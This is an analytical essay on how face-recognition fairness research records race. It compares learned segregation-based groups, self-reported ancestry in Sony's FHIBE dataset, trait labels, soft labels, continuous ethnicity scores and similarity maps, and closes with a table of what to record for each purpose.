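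### The dispute over replacing race

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes describe a dilemma. A system that ignores race repeats the inequality of the society it learns from, but using race labels, even to correct unfairness, helps preserve categories that American law and custom created to rank people.

Benthall and Haynes think segregation keeps racial categories alive. People assign a race to others, then housing, schools and workplaces separate the groups. The separated groups lead unequal lives, and the inequality seems to confirm that the categories are real. They propose that an algorithm should look for the separation itself, without using race labels. For neighbourhoods, the method has five steps:

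1. Describe each person with yes-or-no facts about appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Add up these facts for everyone in a neighbourhood and adjust the totals to give the neighbourhood a profile.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combination of facts on which neighbourhoods differ most.
4. Score each person on that combination, and put everyone above a cut-off in one group and everyone else in another.
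5. Use these groups wherever a fairness test would normally use race.

If dark skin is common in half of a city's neighbourhoods and rare in the rest, while immigrants live everywhere in equal numbers, the groups will depend mostly on skin colour. In another city they might depend on national origin. The method also works on social networks, using pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

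Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested this method. They acknowledge that the groups might not match any recognised race, though they would count finding an unrecognised divide as a benefit. A more likely problem is that neighbourhoods in many cities differ most by income, so the method might mainly separate rich from poor. It also requires people's addresses, which face datasets such as RFW don't have.

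Alex Hanna and colleagues reply in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that replacing racial categories with groups found by an algorithm is "a grave error". People sort one another by race, and this has effects no matter how artificial the categories are, so measuring something else sidesteps the problem. Groups based on where people live may also make little sense in a study of courts or schools. And people would probably treat the new groups as races, as some customers of DNA-testing companies do with genetic ancestry.

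A substitute for race labels can understate a disparity. In an invented example, an employer receives applications from 100 Black and 100 White people and rejects 40% of the Black applicants and 20% of the White ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. A group learned from neighbourhoods contains 70 of the Black applicants and 10 of the White ones. The employer has rejected 37.5% of that group and 25% of everyone else, so the gap appears to be 12.5 points.

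Hanna and colleagues are right about cases like this, where someone discriminates by race. Learned groups could be more useful for studying a lender that avoids whole neighbourhoods, or for finding a divide that no official list includes.

The two sides agree that researchers should examine how race labels came about. Benthall and Haynes recommend storing a note with every label that says who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. This would take little effort, and it would have let later users of RFW resolve many of their questions about the dataset. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race where possible. They cite a study by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of recording race and found that each gave a different picture of inequality.

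### Self-reported ancestry in FHIBE

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has no race labels. Instead, the people pictured reported their own ancestry, nationality, age, pronouns, skin tone and hair type. They gave consent, were paid and can withdraw at any time. The dataset contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, *Nature*, November 2025).

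The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists the answers participants could give about their ancestry. They had to choose at least one of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania) and could add subregions, such as Western Africa or Southern Asia. The form lists 22 subregions, while the paper reports 20 in the dataset. Participants could choose several answers, so a man with a Japanese mother and a Nigerian father could report both Eastern Asia and Western Africa.

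The researchers chose ancestry because no list of races makes sense to people everywhere, and because some countries, such as France, restrict collecting racial data. They acknowledge that some people don't know their family history and that ancestry may not match appearance.

Regions also share some of the faults of racial categories. The Naga woman from Northeast India and a Tamil woman from the other end of the country would both report Southern Asia. The list of answers doesn't specify how far back to trace ancestry, so "Australia and New Zealand" could describe an Aboriginal woman or a man whose family arrived from England in 1850.

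The way researchers count incomplete answers can also hide differences. In FHIBE's analyses, someone who chose only "Africa" counts in all five African subregions. Suppose a system fails on 2% of 100 people who reported Western Africa and 10% of 20 people who reported Northern Africa. If another 100 people reported only "Africa" and the system fails on 3% of them, the calculated rates become 2.5% for Western Africa and 4.2% for Northern Africa, which shrinks the gap from 8 percentage points to less than 2.

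### What FHIBE shows about ancestry

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. Asian ancestry, lighter skin and youth were more common in the groups for which the models worked best, while African ancestry was more common in the groups for which they worked worst.

The pattern depended on the model. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on people with African ancestry and fairly light skin who use the pronoun "he". Another, MTCNN, did best on people with the same ancestry and skin type who use "she".

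Differences were much larger between groups defined by both ancestry and skin tone than between groups defined by only one. This is a good reason to record both, but part of the increase arises because splitting groups tends to widen the gap between the best and the worst. Xiang and colleagues required at least ten people per group and used a strict test of statistical significance, which removes many chance differences but not this effect.

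For face verification, the supplement reports how often three networks correctly matched two pictures of the same person, at a threshold at which they wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Reported ancestry | People | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 638 | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Asia | 689 | 76% | 92% | 94% |
| Americas | 114 | 81% | 96% | 97% |
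| Europe | 126 | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Oceania | 11 | 58% | 72% | 75% |

All three networks did better on people with African ancestry than on people with Asian ancestry, the reverse of the overall trend. The poor figures for Oceania come from only 11 people, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group, so the table can't show whether a single shared threshold would produce more false matches in one group. NIST's results by country of birth suggest that it often would.

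The researchers also tested two vision-language models. When asked what each person had been convicted of, BLIP-2 used words such as "murder" more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". CLIP was more likely to place people with African or Asian ancestry in rural settings. That alone doesn't prove bias, because more of these people may have been photographed in the countryside.

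The researchers ran a better test for indoor and outdoor scenes by blacking out the person and running CLIP again. Its accuracy rose for indoor pictures and fell for outdoor ones, which suggests that the presence of a person made CLIP more likely to classify a scene as outdoor. The effect was strongest for people with African ancestry. Both models are several years old, so newer ones may behave differently.

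### The cost and limits of FHIBE

Collecting 28,703 images cost nearly $308,500. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. After the researchers removed unsuitable pictures, the total came to roughly $74 per released image, excluding the work of 25 staff. A developer could pay this for a test set, but hardly for the millions of images needed to train a large model.

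Compared with the world's population, FHIBE over-represents people with African and Asian ancestry and under-represents older people. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that participants had to pass an English test and couldn't live in mainland China, countries under US sanctions or four American states. The "Eastern Asia" group therefore leaves out most people with ancestry from that region.

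Nobody can check the ancestry reports from the pictures, and Hutiri and Hoag (2025) say in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that no reliability test is possible for such self-reported answers. The supplement gives an agreement score of 0.99 for ancestry between two of the companies that collected the data, but the annotators were handling what participants had reported, not judging ancestry themselves.

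Payment also gave people a reason to misstate their age or origins, because the companies generally paid more for people who were hard to find. Brazilian politicians might similarly gain by choosing a particular racial category. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because the sender might not have been the person pictured. They then checked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14 of them online and removed those 14 too. If the same share of the unchecked people had pictures online, about 57 of them would still be in the dataset, though a picture online doesn't prove fraud.

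Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet for FHIBE forbids using the images to infer race or ethnicity or to test law enforcement tools. These rules protect the participants, but they also bar anyone from using FHIBE to check police face recognition, one of the uses for which an unbiased test matters most.

### Labelling one trait at a time

Annotators can record visible traits instead of deciding whether a face is East Asian. In *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (2022), Yucer and colleagues proposed six: skin type, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair type and hair colour. An annotator could describe the Naga woman's eyelids and hair without deciding whether she is South Asian or East Asian.

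Trait labels are most useful for finding out why a system fails. Xiang and colleagues found that face detectors did worse on people who use "he" than on people who use "she". For RetinaFace, a major reason was a lack of visible hair, which usually meant baldness in the "he" group and headwear in the "she" group. Baldness made the face harder to find, while headwear often left a clear outline around it. A developer who knew only about the gap between the groups might have collected more pictures of men, when the model needed more pictures of bald people.

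A person detector did better on darker skin in the FHIBE dataset but on lighter skin in another dataset, FACET. In FHIBE, the difference was not statistically significant among pictures that showed most of the body, so hidden arms and legs were a more likely cause of the errors than skin colour.

Some traits are easier to label consistently than others. FHIBE's makers compared the two companies' labels with those of their own experts. For questions with one answer, the score they used is the share of comparisons in which the labels match. Hair type scored 0.81 for one company and 0.84 for the other, but skin tone scored only 0.53 and 0.48. Hutiri and Hoag's crowdwork sheet gives 0.75 as a generally acceptable level. Skin tone therefore needs repeated labels or measurements, even on a scale with only six steps.

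A trait-by-trait test also needs a varied set of faces. Curly hair, dark skin and full lips often occur together, so a higher error rate for curly hair may be due to one of the other traits. Researchers can compare people who differ in only one trait, but six traits with three values each produce 729 combinations, and most datasets would have no faces for many of them.

Hanna and colleagues support recording appearance in computer vision, but warn that detailed facial measurements could revive attempts to read people's character from their faces. They also warn against treating appearance as race. Labels for visible traits can't be used to detect discrimination based on a surname or accent.

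### Keeping annotators' disagreements

If six of ten annotators call a man Middle Eastern and four call him White, a dataset can store those shares instead of the majority answer. Machine-learning researchers call this a soft label. It records how those ten annotators see the man.

Researchers can use the shares as weights when they calculate error rates. A mistake on this man would count as 0.6 of a mistake for the Middle Eastern group and 0.4 for the White group. This avoids arbitrarily assigning him to one group, but it makes the error rates of groups that share many ambiguous faces look more alike, because the same mistakes count towards both.

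The main drawback is the number of annotators needed. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose "Middle Eastern", the share in a sample of three will typically be off by about 28 percentage points. The typical error is about 15 points with ten annotators and about 9 with 30. Labelling 10,000 faces 30 times each takes 300,000 judgements, so a team with a small budget might use many annotators only for faces on which the first few disagree.

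Annotators may split in the same way because a picture is blurred, because the person in it looks like people from several groups, or because American and Lebanese annotators use "White" differently. A dataset therefore also needs an "unsure" option and some facts about the annotators. FHIBE is a useful example, though not for race labels. Where several annotators labelled the same thing, it includes each answer separately, with an anonymous number for the annotator and any personal details the annotator agreed to share.

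### Continuous ethnicity scores

In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), Neto, Damer and colleagues replace a yes-or-no label with a score for how strongly someone belongs to a group. They give "How Asian is my Asian sample?" as an example of the question a dataset maker should ask. They use the scores to decide which people to remove from BUPT-Balancedface, whose four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian) are equal in size.

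Their simplest method works like this:

1. Take a trained face recognition network and add a layer that gives each image four scores, one for each group.
2. Average the scores over all of a person's images. A woman with the label "Indian" might average 0.7 for Indian, 0.2 for Asian and 0.05 for each of the others.
3. For each group, average its members' scores for their own label.
4. Find the group with the lowest average, and remove its lowest-scoring member.
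5. Recalculate the averages and repeat until enough people are gone.

Each removal raises the average of the group with the lowest average, so the groups slowly become more alike. They also become unequal in size. Asians started with the highest average, so none of the first 3,500 people removed were Asian. Another version adds up a person's image scores instead of averaging them, which favours people with many images.

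Neto and colleagues trained recognition networks on the reduced datasets and tested them on RFW. For comparison, they removed the same number of people at random. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups, in percentage points, so lower is more equal.

| People left | How people were removed | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Average | Spread |
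|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | None removed | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 1.39 |
| 21,000 | At random | 95.8% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 93.9% | 1.44 |
| 21,000 | By average score | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 1.11 |
| 21,000 | By total score | 96.3% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 1.11 |
| 14,000 | At random | 93.8% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 1.62 |
| 14,000 | By average score | 92.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 0.55 |

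The network trained on 21,000 people chosen by total score gave the best result. It lost almost no accuracy with a quarter fewer people, and its results were more equal. Some of this advantage over random removal probably comes from keeping people with more pictures. Removal by average score, which ignores the number of pictures, still narrowed the spread but hardly changed overall accuracy.

The most equal result, with 14,000 people, came partly from lower accuracy for Caucasians, which does not help the people the system fails to recognise. Compared with random removal, accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for Africans and fell by almost 2 for Caucasians. Compared with the full dataset, accuracy was lower for every group, including Africans.

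Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Removing 1,000 people at random raised accuracy for Africans from 93.4% to 93.8%, even though it left less training data. With a larger network and 24,500 people, removing people by total score gave higher accuracy for all four groups than removing them at random, but the accuracy was less equal across groups.

### Whether the scores only measure typicality

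The scores still depend on the four labels they are meant to improve. Neto and colleagues trained the scoring layer on BUPT-Balancedface's own labels, then used it to score the same dataset. A high Caucasian score means the classifier can easily place the picture with others labelled Caucasian. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't mean the person fits a definition of Caucasian. A score of 0.7 for "Asian" therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a person's ancestors were Asian. The four scores must also add up to 1, so a Quechua farmer from Peru would be scored as a mix of four groups that all exclude him.

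In each round, the method removes the person who fits the label worst, so it is open to the objection that it removes the least typical people and ranks everyone else by how typical they look. A Naga actress labelled "Indian" because of her nationality would probably score low for Indian and be among the first removed.

Many low scorers may have the wrong label, but that can't explain the whole effect of removing them. When Neto and colleagues gave everyone the label with the highest score and repeated the removals, the results were still more equal than with random removal. They also found that low scores didn't simply reflect poor picture quality. Relabelling would probably keep the actress in the dataset as Asian, because her label would then depend on her looks rather than her nationality.

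A stronger defence is that typical faces are more useful for training. One experiment tested this by halving one group at a time, keeping either its highest-scoring or its lowest-scoring members. The network reached 92.8% accuracy on African faces when trained with the highest-scoring Africans, compared with 90.0% with the lowest-scoring ones. For Indians, the figures were 94.7% and 93.8%. For Asians and Caucasians, the choice made almost no difference.

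But these accuracies come from RFW, which includes Africans only if software had consistently classified them as African. Training on typical faces will tend to improve accuracy on a test made of typical faces, but that test can't show whether the network became worse at recognising Ethiopians or Nagas. Researchers could find out by training on the reduced sets and testing on people from named ethnic groups. Until then, the fairness gains have been shown only for the kinds of faces in RFW.

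Dataset makers could more safely use the scores to decide whom to add. They could look at the lowest-scoring people, correct the labels that are plainly wrong, and collect more pictures of people like the other low scorers.

### Similarity without categories

Annotators can also compare faces without naming any group. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), by Jerone Andrews, Przemyslaw Joniak and Alice Xiang, uses more than 600,000 judgements of which face in a set of three is least like the other two. A model learns from these to place faces on a kind of map, with faces that people see as similar close together. The Naga woman's position would depend on whom she looks like and would not require a label.

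Such a map can show whether a dataset has many faces of one kind and few of another, and whether a system's mistakes cluster in one area. It can't show who the people in that area are, so someone still has to look at the faces or ask for more information. The judgements also depend on who makes them, as Andrews and colleagues found that annotators from different demographic groups weighted features differently. A set of 1,000 faces forms about 166 million sets of three, so collecting every comparison is impossible and the model has to learn from a small sample.

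Xiang and colleagues compared whole datasets using a kind of similarity that is easier to obtain, calculated by a general image network. Their measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of clearly different images in a set. A set of 100 images would score 1 if they were all copies of one picture and 100 if they had nothing in common. FHIBE scored 69.6, compared with 41.9 for another dataset collected with consent and 151.2 for MIAP, a dataset of images from the web.

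Much of that variety comes from the backgrounds. When the researchers kept only the part of each picture containing the person, FHIBE's score fell to 28.7 and MIAP's to 53.9. Differences in clothing and pose can also raise these scores, so a high score doesn't mean that a dataset includes people of many origins.

### Choosing what to record

Race is still needed for testing whether a person or system treats people differently because of their race. If Black customers complain that a shop's cameras flag them more often, a test by skin tone might miss lighter-skinned Black customers, and a test by African ancestry might include Egyptians whom the guards would not regard as Black. Observed race, judged by several people who live in the area, would suit this test better. A survey of loan decisions needs self-identified race, chosen from categories that local people recognise, because lenders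 may know customers' names and backgrounds as well as their faces.

To fix the cameras, an engineer needs to know whether the problem comes from dark skin in poor light, a hairstyle or the height of the camera. A dataset maker who wants to know which people are missing needs finer groups than any racial category provides.

Recording everything would cost more and expose more of people's private lives, so the table lists the most useful information for each purpose.

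| Purpose | What to record | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding discrimination | Self-identified race on a locally recognised list, or observed race with every annotator's answer kept; who assigned each label, and when | The technical cause of an error, and differences between ethnic groups within a race |
| Finding optical causes of error | Skin tone, hair, face shape, pose, lighting and camera position for each picture | Unfair treatment based on names, accents or assumptions about race |
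| Checking coverage | Self-reported ancestry by subregion, and ethnic group where possible, with several answers allowed; a similarity measure as a further check | Whether a system works equally well for everyone the dataset includes |
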